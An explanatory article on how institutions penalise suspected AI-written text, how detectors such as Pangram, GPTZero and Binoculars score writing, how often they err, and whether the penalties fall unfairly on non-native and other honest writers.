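# Harm to non-native speakers and legitimate users from penalties on AI-assisted text

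## What is being penalised, and the argument against it

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, universities, journals, conferences, publishers and websites have started to reject, label or punish writing they believe an AI model wrote. Some use a detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether it is AI-written. Others use a style rule, an informal or coded cue such as a list of suspect words or a punctuation habit. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has targeted posts with "it's not X, it's Y" phrasing, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. Both methods produce a flag, a verdict by software or a reader that a text is AI-written.

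Critics say that flagging text as AI-generated and penalising its writers hurts people who wrote every word themselves, especially non-native writers. They say it also hurts people who used AI without wronging anyone. Defenders of the penalties reply that generated text is swamping editors and readers and lets students pass courses without learning much.

### Penalties, from a label to lost work

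The mildest measure is a label. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack gave readers a button that scans a post and shows the percentage of AI text in it. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*, a company spokesperson denied that this is a penalty, because the scan doesn't affect which posts readers discover and writers can switch it off. Some writers were unconvinced, since a single false score could permanently damage a reputation.

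LinkedIn goes further by leaving generic AI posts up but often showing them only to the author's direct contacts, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Members can now also report such posts with a "seems like AI slop" button. More than a million people clicked it in its first two weeks, and views of posts that LinkedIn classed as slop fell by 40% within a few weeks, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

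Other institutions refuse the text. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 position papers without review, largely because of a detector's scores. Universities can fail or suspend students. At Yale's School of Management, an honour committee gave an executive-MBA student a failing grade over alleged AI use in a final exam, and the school suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming" with the committee, Yale Daily News reported. He sued, alleging bias against him as a non-native writer. Yale contends that he ignored requests for his original document, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*.

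The ghostwriter Sally McGraw believes she lost a job because AI detectors flagged her writing sample. The prospective client had emailed her to say that several detectors had flagged it, but told NPR for *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that the decision was based on experience and fit.

### From proofreading to full generation

"Used AI" covers a lot of ground, and much of the quarrel comes from people picturing different parts of it.

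| Degree of AI involvement | What the person supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing | Everything | Nothing |
| Grammar correction | Substance and wording | Fixes to spelling, punctuation and grammar |
| Polishing | Substance and a full draft | Smoother phrasing; at the heavy end, rebuilt sentences |
| Translation | Substance and a full text in another language | Nearly all the wording in the new language |
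| Drafting from notes | Points, data or an outline | The prose, and often the links between the points |
| Full generation | A topic or an instruction | Substance and wording |

Text is AI-assisted when its substance comes from a person and a model has corrected, polished or translated the wording. It is AI-generated when both wording and substance come mainly from the model. Text that a model drafts from notes can be either, depending on how much the notes contain. The NeurIPS chairs put a passage that a model builds from a one-sentence plan in the same category as fully generated text.

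Institutions draw the line at different points in this table, so the same AI-polished paragraph can be acceptable on one site and break the rules on another. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asks users not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which on its face rules out even a grammar check. English-language Wikipedia voted in March 2026 to bar generated articles, but Quartz noted that editors may still use AI for basic copy-editing of their own writing, and for translation if they know the source language well enough to check the result. The NeurIPS chairs accepted proofreading and light copy-editing, and called heavy copy-editing and translation borderline. At the permissive end, Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy*, which covers publishers on its news portal, classes even a document that a model wrote from a single prompt as AI-assisted, provided a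 person reviewed it.

In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) separates the question of who wrote the words from the question of who controlled the ideas. Some authors do both themselves, some hand both to a model, and others have their own ideas but get a model to write them up. Outside teaching, she argues, readers mostly care about who controlled the ideas, but a detector examines only the words. It therefore can't directly distinguish an author who delegated only the writing from one who also delegated the thinking.

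### Errors, legitimate help and abuse

A false positive is a text that a person wrote without AI but that a detector or reader flags as AI-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that are flagged. If a university scans 2,000 unaided essays and the detector flags 20, the rate is 1%. A false negative is AI text that passes as human.

A detector's success rate doesn't show how many innocent writers it flags, though people often quote it as if it did. Software that flagged every text would catch all the generated ones, but it would also flag every human-written one. LinkedIn claimed that in early tests it correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time, but The Decoder pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how often it wrongly flags legitimate posts.

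A flag on AI-assisted text is not a false positive in this sense, because a model did contribute to the wording. But the flag doesn't establish that the author did anything wrong. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* warns universities against equating a high score with misconduct, since the score may reflect AI use that the student openly disclosed.

Legitimate assistance is AI help that the rules of the setting allow and that does not mislead the reader about what matters there. Abuse is use of AI that deceives, evades a fair rule or shifts burdens onto others, such as spam or a generated exam essay. Some uses fit neither definition. Suppose a non-native writer uses AI to fix her articles and prepositions despite a site's ban on AI editing. This is not legitimate assistance, because it breaks the rules, but it is not abuse either if the ban is unfair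 and she has misled no one about anything important. Much of the dispute is about people in her position.

### The argument in five premises

The critics' case comes in many versions. Put together, it runs:

1. Detectors and style rules flag people who used no AI.
2. These errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
3. Much AI assistance is legitimate, and those groups rely on it more, so even correct flags burden them.
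4. The penalties do more harm than the abuse they stop.
5. Other checks could stop the abuse at lower cost.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise outright. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a New York judge reversed Adelphi University's disciplinary measures against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record, after he showed that he had written the paper himself with help from the school's tutors. Germain, in *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*, had already described Kimberly Gasuras, an Ohio reporter with 24 years' experience who said she never used AI but lost work because a detector flagged her writing. It is still unclear how common such cases are, and a handful of reports can't settle that.

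Premise 2 is a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a rule burdens one group more than others without mentioning that group. The claim became prominent because of a 2023 Stanford study that found several detectors biased against non-native writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that non-native writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler syntax, as does much generated text. Newer work disputes which group is most affected. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that the persistent errors occur in formal prose by native speakers, and that detectors can distinguish non-native English from AI text quite well. Critics also name other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), for instance, discusses anecdotal reports that both readers and software mistake autistic people's writing for AI text.

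The third premise concerns people who did use AI. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a non-native writer described thinking through and drafting a comment based on personal experience, then asking a model to check its grammar and phrasing. The site removed the comment as model-generated. The writer has since edited out anything "too smooth" and sometimes put non-native quirks back in to avoid another flag. A native speaker with an equally good idea would have needed the model less. This is one person's account, though, and the general claim that non-native writers rely more on such help needs separate evidence.

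Premise 4 requires comparing the losses that penalties cause legitimate users with all the abuse that penalties catch or deter. A nursing student at Australian Catholic University had a transcript that read "results withheld" for the six months the university took to clear her. She told RNZ (2025) that she was convinced this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate post. Other losses are less visible. For example, McGraw told NPR that she now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas so that her writing looks human. The abuse that penalties deter is hard to count because those essays are never submitted.

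The alternatives in premise 5 are provenance, reputation and content checks. A provenance check uses a watermark, a label or a record of how a text was written to trace where it came from. A reputation check is based on the past conduct or standing of the author or account. A content check covers what the text says, including its facts, references and originality.

The argument can survive without some of its premises. A perfect detector would remove premises 1 and 2, which are about mistakes. Premise 3 would still hold, and the detector might even make things worse for the LessWrong writer, whose polished comments it would catch every time. But a rule can make mistakes and burden some people more than others and still be worth having, so critics also need premise 4 or premise 5. Premise 4 compares the penalties with doing nothing. Premise 5 compares them with doing something else, and if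 it is true, critics can concede that penalties do more good than harm and still call them the wrong choice. If both fail, the first three premises still show that the penalties harm some people, which would be a reason for better appeals and lighter sanctions but a weak reason for abolition.

### The case for penalties

Defenders of the penalties start from the volume of AI text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over English-language web pages. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship; among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. False positives can explain little of the rise, because the same detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in the samples from before ChatGPT, so critics' distrust of detectors is a weak objection here.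 A stronger objection is that the count includes pages a model "substantially edited", some of which are presumably innocent.

The volume of AI-generated text is a practical problem for the people who have to deal with it. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). NPR reported that the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Wikipedia's volunteers adopted their ban because editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

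Generated text also moves work from writers to readers. The NeurIPS chairs grant that an author could use a model only to rephrase her own ideas and check every line of its output. But reviewers cannot tell whether she did, so they have to verify the paper themselves. The chairs think it is fairer for authors who use AI heavily to keep records of how they worked. This also bears on premise 5, because judging each submission on its merits is the obvious alternative to a detector, and Jessica argues that the surge in submissions is making that impractical.

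Another complaint is deception. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, told readers that the problem is a mismatch between what they expect and what they get, according to McPhee. Someone who subscribes to a columnist may feel cheated to learn that a model wrote the column, even if every fact in it is right. In education the damage is more basic, because teachers read an essay as evidence of what the student can do, and a generated essay doesn't show that. Jessica is otherwise wary of equating authorship with typing, but she makes an exception for teaching because it is very hard to teach people to think if they don't write down their own ideas.

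Defenders have two replies to the charge of unfairness. One is that detectors have improved. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes a test of four detectors in which the best flagged almost no human writing. The other is that non-native writers need AI's help less than they fear. The moderator of Hacker News, who posts as dang, wrote that the site would be better off with what such users originally wrote and wants to hear them "in their own voice". That may well be true of Hacker News, but one reply to the LessWrong post argued that readers tend by reflex to take broken English as a sign of weaker thought, so a writer who gives up the model may lose credibility.

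### Four test cases

Much of the disagreement comes down to which of these people a rule catches, and what happens to them afterwards.

- A student writes a term paper unaided in her second language. Any flag on it is a false positive, and she may have nothing but her drafts to prove it.
- A scientist writes up her own experiment and has a model polish the English. The results and the argument are hers, while many of the sentences are now the model's. A flag would be correct. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on the journal's rules, and on whether those rules are fair.
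- A student hands in a generated essay as his own. A flag would be correct here too, and this is abuse, because the essay was supposed to show what he had learned. His text may look much like the scientist's to a detector.
- An operator posts hundreds of generated reviews of products that nobody has tried. The deception lies in the invented experience, and AI makes it cheap to repeat. Hired typists could produce the same fake reviews by hand, and a detector that worked perfectly would pass every one of them.

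## How detectors score a text

A detector has no access to the student's drafts, the scientist's data or the operator's posting history. It also does not use watermarks, the hidden signals that a developer can build into a model's output.

*Style as a Confound* sorts detectors into three families. Token-statistics methods measure how predictable the words are. Zero-shot methods compare that predictability with what a model would be expected to produce in the same place, and need no examples of AI text to train on. Trained classifiers learn the difference from large collections of human and AI text. GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, used token statistics when it began in January 2023 but is now a trained classifier, as are its main rivals.

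### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token a probability of coming next, and it writes by repeatedly picking from the likely ones. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to find the probability of each token the author used. If most of the probabilities are high, the text resembles what the model could have written.

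Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number, where N is the number of tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token given the preceding tokens))

If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8, roughly equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A phrase with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Because it is less predictable, a perplexity detector rates it as more likely to be human-written. Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* gives the example "Hi there, I am an AI", after which a model would assign a much higher probability to "assistant" than to "potato".

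GPTZero's first detector also used burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a document. For example, the four sentences of one text might have perplexities of 20, 21, 19 and 20, and those of another 5, 45, 8 and 22. Both texts average 20, but the first is much more even. Tian reasoned that people vary their phrasing as they write, while a model applies the same rule throughout, so the more even text looks more like AI writing.

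No single perplexity cut-off works for all texts. Tian suggested that a text scoring above 85 was more likely than not to be human, but acknowledged that there is no absolute scale. The score depends on the model used to measure it, and heavily on genre. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured Czech texts with a small Llama model. Human writing from a national corpus, mostly news and magazines, had a typical perplexity of about 27, compared with about 8.5 for GPT-4o texts modelled on it. A cut-off between the two would separate them well, but it would also flag most thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, which were written before ChatGPT existed and typically scored about 10.

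Detectors that rely on perplexity can mistake any predictable human writing for AI, including stock phrases and the set formulas of a discipline. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that these detectors also fail on famous documents that models have seen many times in training, such as the Declaration of Independence. Al Ali and colleagues note that a limited vocabulary lowers the perplexity of non-native writing, while grammar mistakes raise it, because a misspelt or wrongly inflected word is improbable. Which effect is stronger has to be measured, and the answer may differ between languages.

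### Zero-shot methods

Perplexity can also make AI text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a passage GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Its perplexity was well above the average for human writing because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together. The passage was quite predictable given the prompt, which a detector doesn't have.

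Their detector, Binoculars, deals with this by using two closely related language models. It first computes the ordinary perplexity of the text under one of them. It then computes a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's own predictions are, on average, according to the other model at each point in the same text. This gives an estimate of how unpredictable a machine's writing would be in that context. The score is a ratio:

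score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Human text scores around 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below about 0.9. The capybara passage scored 0.73. It was unpredictable, but much less so than its odd subject would suggest.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar correction by comparing a text with alternative wordings. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, produced around a hundred lightly reworded versions of a text and checked whether they were less probable than the original. Rewording usually makes a model's own text less probable, because that text already consists of likely words, but it can make human text more or less probable. To reduce computation, Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and samples 10,000 alternatives for each token from a model's predictions. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real text's log-probability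 exceeds the average for the alternatives. AI text typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0. The method ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

Fast-DetectGPT corrects for text that is simply predictable. Nearly every person and nearly every model would continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a plain perplexity detector counts that as a sign of AI. In Fast-DetectGPT, almost all the sampled alternatives are also "Paris", so the writer's choice is no more probable than the average alternative and adds almost nothing to the score. The evidence comes from places where many words would have fit and the writer kept using the ones to which the model gives the highest probability.

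Binoculars can still make mistakes. A person who habitually picks the most conventional word will score closer to a machine, and heavy copy-editing could push a text in the same direction. The correction doesn't fully handle memorised text either. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written, with the US Constitution the most machine-like at 0.76. They consider this consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is whether a similar language model could have generated the text. A model could reproduce the Constitution. But when a student is accused of cheating, the accusation is that a model did generate her essay.

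Zero-shot detectors can also go out of date, because they rely on probabilities from the models they run on. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars on two Llama-2 models from 2023 and tested it on peer reviews written by much newer models. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of human reviews, it flagged fewer than 2% of the AI-written ones. GPTZero's staff have an obvious interest in such a result, but their explanation that the old models no longer predict what the new ones write is plausible.

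### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a neural network that has processed many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusted itself until its predictions matched the labels. Nobody tells it which features to use. Emi and Spero, who work at the detection company Pangram Labs, described their 2024 procedure in unusual detail:

1. They gathered about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, so that hardly any could be AI text with the wrong label.
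2. They took a sample of these and had a language model write a "mirror" of each one. For a restaurant review, the prompt asked for a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. For an essay, the model first suggested a title and then wrote a new essay under it.
3. They trained a first classifier on about 40,000 texts from each type of writing.
4. They ran that classifier over the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged.
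5. They added up to 10,000 of these mistakes from each type of writing, together with a new mirror of each, and trained the classifier again. They repeated the last two steps for as long as the results improved.

Mirrors stop the classifier from relying on shortcuts such as topic. If the human texts were restaurant reviews and the AI texts were essays about climate change, it could label every text correctly by topic alone. The last two steps are called hard-negative mining. Most texts are so easy to classify that adding more of them improves the network almost not at all, and accuracy stalled at about 98% even with a million random examples. Human texts that resemble AI writing are much more informative. Hard-negative mining cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on millions of human documents kept out of training.

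Those documents came from the same collections as the training texts, though, which makes the test easier than real use. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) describes how this once misled Pangram. An early version did very well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand, because the human articles in the downloaded dataset had strangely formatted pronunciation guides and the classifier had learned to rely on them. Adam and colleagues found similar problems, including a set of scientific papers in which the human texts were all in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, while the AI texts looked normal. Developers can remove such quirks once they notice them. They also acknowledge that scores on familiar kinds of text are "overly optimistic".

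A classifier can therefore confuse AI authorship with other features that correlated with the AI label in its training data, such as formatting, genre or polish. It is also less accurate on kinds of writing that were rare in that data. Emi says recipes and poems are difficult to classify, and advises against screening outlines, short bullet lists and text written from a template. In 2024 Pangram had 15 million reviews to train on but only 23,000 student essays, too few for hard-negative mining. Both companies have since trained their software to recognise AI-polished human writing as a separate category, and Pangram's EditLens scores the extent of AI editing.

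### What the leading products use in 2026

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors. It described Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers but wrote that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. But GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, a help page updated in July 2026, states that the company dropped both measures in autumn 2023. GPTZero has added to the confusion, because Tian's article now opens with the same notice but further down still counts the statistical approach among the "seven 'indicators'" of GPTZero's model.

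In their technical paper, Adam and colleagues describe a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled text. They chose this approach because such systems did better than perplexity-style methods on familiar kinds of writing. The scoring process they describe does not involve computing perplexity. The exact architecture is secret, however, and a neural network could in principle learn to respond to predictability without being designed to. Al Ali and colleagues checked for this in Czech by testing whether detector scores rose and fell with perplexity among texts of the same origin. They concluded that current detectors, including a commercial one, work well without relying on perplexity.

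The familiar explanation for bias against non-native writers is that they use predictable words and detectors flag predictable text. This fits the products of early 2023 much better than those that universities and publishers can buy now. The newer products could still be unfair to non-native writers, but for some other reason. Researchers still use open-source detectors based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and some smaller websites may do so too.

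### Windows and percentages

A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it scores a long document in pieces, called windows. GPTZero cuts the document into windows that don't overlap and combines the results. According to Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?*, its software uses overlapping segments of a few hundred words to score each sentence in context. Pangram 3.1 splits any text longer than 1,024 tokens. The latest version of Pangram uses overlapping windows of 512 tokens and labels every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*.

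A detector's verdict can depend on how it combines the scores of a text's windows. If nine of a thesis chapter's ten windows score 0.05 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.14, which looks human, but the maximum is 0.95, which looks like AI. Using the maximum would catch a single pasted page of AI text, but it would also give a long human text more chances to be flagged. If each window had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a 20-window document would have an 18% chance of at least one. Adam and colleagues list the average, the median and the maximum as possible methods but don't disclose which one GPTZero uses.

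The percentage a teacher or editor sees means different things in different products. A score of 50% could mean that the software classifies half the text as AI-generated, or that it estimates a 50% chance that the whole text is. GPTZero reports a probability for each verdict, and Barlow warns in *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*, on GPTZero's website, that this is not the percentage of the document that AI wrote. GPTZero has a separate "mixed" category for documents written partly by humans and partly by AI.

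Turnitin's percentage covers only the continuous prose that its software can assess, according to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*. If a 2,000-word lab report contains 500 words of such prose, a score of 40% refers to 200 words, a tenth of the report. Pangram describes its percentage as the share of a document that is AI-generated or AI-assisted. A scientist who had a model polish her paper could therefore get the same overall percentage as a student who handed in a generated essay. Pangram's *Python package* gives programmers separate figures for the two categories, which would be more useful to editors too.

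These shares add up the pieces that the detector classed as AI, errors included, so even they don't measure how much of the text a model wrote. An essay that a student wrote entirely by herself can score 100% if the detector gets every window wrong, which is quite possible when her style is the same throughout.

### Where to set the threshold

To turn a score into a flag, someone has to choose a threshold. Human and AI texts overlap in their scores, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Here is how that might look for an imaginary detector that scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 generated ones from 0 to 1:

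| Flag essays that score above | Human essays flagged | Generated essays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 250 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A better detector would reduce both errors at once, which is what hard-negative mining is meant to do.

Detection companies generally say that they would rather miss AI text than accuse a human writer. Emi contrasts this with cancer screening, where a missed case is the worse mistake. During training, Pangram penalises the network more heavily for misclassifying a human document than an AI one, then sets the threshold using millions of test documents. With version 3.1, Pangram aims to make false positives five times less likely than misses. GPTZero changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" verdicts to "human". Turnitin puts an asterisk on scores from 1% to 20% because false positives are more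 common there.

The right threshold depends on what happens to people who are flagged. A university that might suspend a student has reason to accept many misses, while a website that only shows a post to fewer readers could tolerate more false alarms. Adam and colleagues let advanced users of GPTZero choose their own threshold but expect most won't. So the company that sells the detector usually decides how many innocent writers to flag to catch more AI text.

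## How often detectors are wrong

Researchers measure a detector's errors on texts whose origin they already know. They nearly always use human writing from before ChatGPT's release, and they generate the AI writing themselves by prompting models. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on such texts.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the test of four detectors that Chicago Booth described. Three of the detectors were commercial products. The fourth was an open-source classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on text from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, taken from news articles, blog posts, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude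 Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

With the threshold halfway up the scale, at 0.5, the detectors made these errors:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

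The open-source classifier missed little AI text only because it flagged almost everything. A small website that chose it to save money would accuse nearly all its honest contributors of using AI.

Originality.ai's worst result, on text by Claude Opus 4, depends heavily on the threshold. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold separately for each genre, the detector missed less than 5% of any model's text in any genre. But for novels, that meant flagging every text that scored above 0.003. They also chose the best thresholds using the test texts themselves, which a buyer can't do.

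Detectors were least reliable on short texts. Even with tuned thresholds, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the human-written Amazon reviews, which average 80 words, but none of the résumés, which average about 790. According to eesel AI, Pangram treats anything under 50 words as out of scope. That excludes many of the comments and reviews that websites would most like to screen.

Jabarian and Imas suggest a better way to choose between detectors. An institution first sets a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on a set of human-written texts, and compares how much AI text each one catches. A university that would accept at most one false flag per 200 human-written essays would set the cap at 0.5%. Only Pangram met that cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did much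 better with a cap of 1%.

Even with a false-positive cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only around 1% of the text from most models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single mistake in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so any lower cap just means "no errors in this sample". Accuracy data also can't settle where a university should set its cap. Requarth points out in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* that people differ in how much risk of a false accusation they will accept, which is a question of values.

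Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial products in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were among the 165 fiction passages. In the Chicago test, it had flagged only 0.25% of the novel excerpts, which came from books published before 2000. The software may have changed between the tests, but a rate measured on old novels also seems to be a poor guide to modern short stories.

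Epoch AI then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from basic prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. For another 297 passages, it gave the model five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. A student who pastes in five of her old essays before asking for a new one may therefore be much harder to catch than one who only types in the question. People can also disguise generated text with rewriting tools or by hand, with varying success.

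### Pangram's own figures

Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* (2024) gave a false-positive rate of 0.19% on almost 2,000 documents. Emi later put the rate at roughly 1 in 10,000. For Pangram 4, released in July 2026, the company reports a rate of 0.0041%, or about one error per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). The company also says Pangram 4 catches 99.66% of AI text. Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* reported in August 2026 that scientists and publishers are testing the new generation of detectors.

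The 0.0041% comes from a million samples of English web text, according to eesel AI, so it represents about 41 mistakes. Other kinds of writing can have very different rates. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for an earlier version, reports a false positive rate of 0.49% for poetry, about 25 times the 0.02% for English academic writing.

Outside checks also suggest that the current false positive rate is very low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages (0.01%) from a control period in which AI text should be almost absent. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 had no false positives but caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents, somewhat less than the company reports for version 4. Pangram 4 does worse in other languages, and caught only 71% of the machine-written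 texts in a non-English benchmark in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is p and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n human texts without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. A detector with a true rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result on 495 texts:

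(1 − 0.006)^495 ≈ 0.05

By the usual 95% standard, Epoch AI's result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. When a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts tested.

Smaller tests prove less. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors when Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human texts. Joseph Reagle, who teaches a course on digital communication, ran Pangram on 278 reading responses that his students had written before ChatGPT. It classified them all as human, he reports in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* (2026). This is how the tests of Pangram compare:

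| Test | Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Reagle | 278 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The last column gives the highest rates that the tests haven't ruled out, and the true rates are probably lower. But these limits assume that errors are independent, and Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector tends to get all of an author's passages right or all of them wrong, the test is equivalent to little more than 99 independent texts, and the limit rises to about 3%. To confirm a rate of 0.01%, a university would need about 30,000 independent texts with no errors. Few universities could run such a test, so for rates this low they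 mostly have to rely on the company's figures.

### How many flags are wrong

Pangram's false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that it flags a human-written text. This is easy to misread. Very Fine Print's *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a post by someone who runs an online romance-book community, describes the rate as the chance that a flagged text was written by a human. Calculating that chance also requires the base rate, which is the share of all the texts that are AI-written.

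Imagine a university that runs 10,000 essays through a detector. The detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, it catches 950 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 honest ones. That makes 1,040 flags, of which 91% are right. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

share of flags that are right = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

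| Essays that are AI-written | False-positive rate | AI-written essays caught | Innocent writers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 950 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 95 | about 1 | 99% |

In the second row, more than half of the accused students are innocent, although the detector is as accurate as in the first. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, almost every flag is right in both cases. The warning that most flags could be false therefore applies when AI use is rare and the detector is mediocre. It applies much less to the best current products, if their real error rates even roughly match the reported ones.

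AI use is often common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-generated, although the programme prohibited it. The base rate can also change quickly. Pangram detected AI in 42% of the responses Reagle sampled from autumn 2025. The next spring, he told students he was checking every response and gave AI-written ones a zero, and the share fell to 6%. He doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. If a penalty deters people from using AI, a larger share of the remaining flags will be mistakes.

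Even a very low false positive rate harms some people when a detector checks enough texts. If 10% of 10 million essays are AI-written, a rate of 0.01% would still mean 900 false accusations. Each student's risk also grows with the number of essays they submit. Again assuming that errors are independent, someone who writes 40 honest essays at university would have a 33% chance of at least one flag at a rate of 1%, and a 0.4% chance at 0.01%.

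### Whether the detectors had seen the test texts

A detector could score well on old human writing because its developers trained it on the same texts, labeled as human. Jabarian and Imas used public collections such as Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg novels, and Epoch AI used work available online. Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train on public benchmarks, so a good score on an old one is weak evidence of a detector's accuracy.

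Very Fine Print tested the detector Pangram on scans of 45 old books that had no e-book edition and no copy in the Internet Archive. Pangram divided the nearly 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and labelled four of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. All four contained tables that the scanning software, itself an AI system, had invented on blank pages, so Pangram made no mistakes on the books' original text. Someone who scans a handwritten essay could still get into trouble if the software adds text and nobody compares the flagged passage with the original.

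GPTZero also did well on private documents. Isley and colleagues found that it flagged virtually no application essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. These essays are unlikely to be online. Memorised texts may inflate some benchmark scores, but they can't explain these results.

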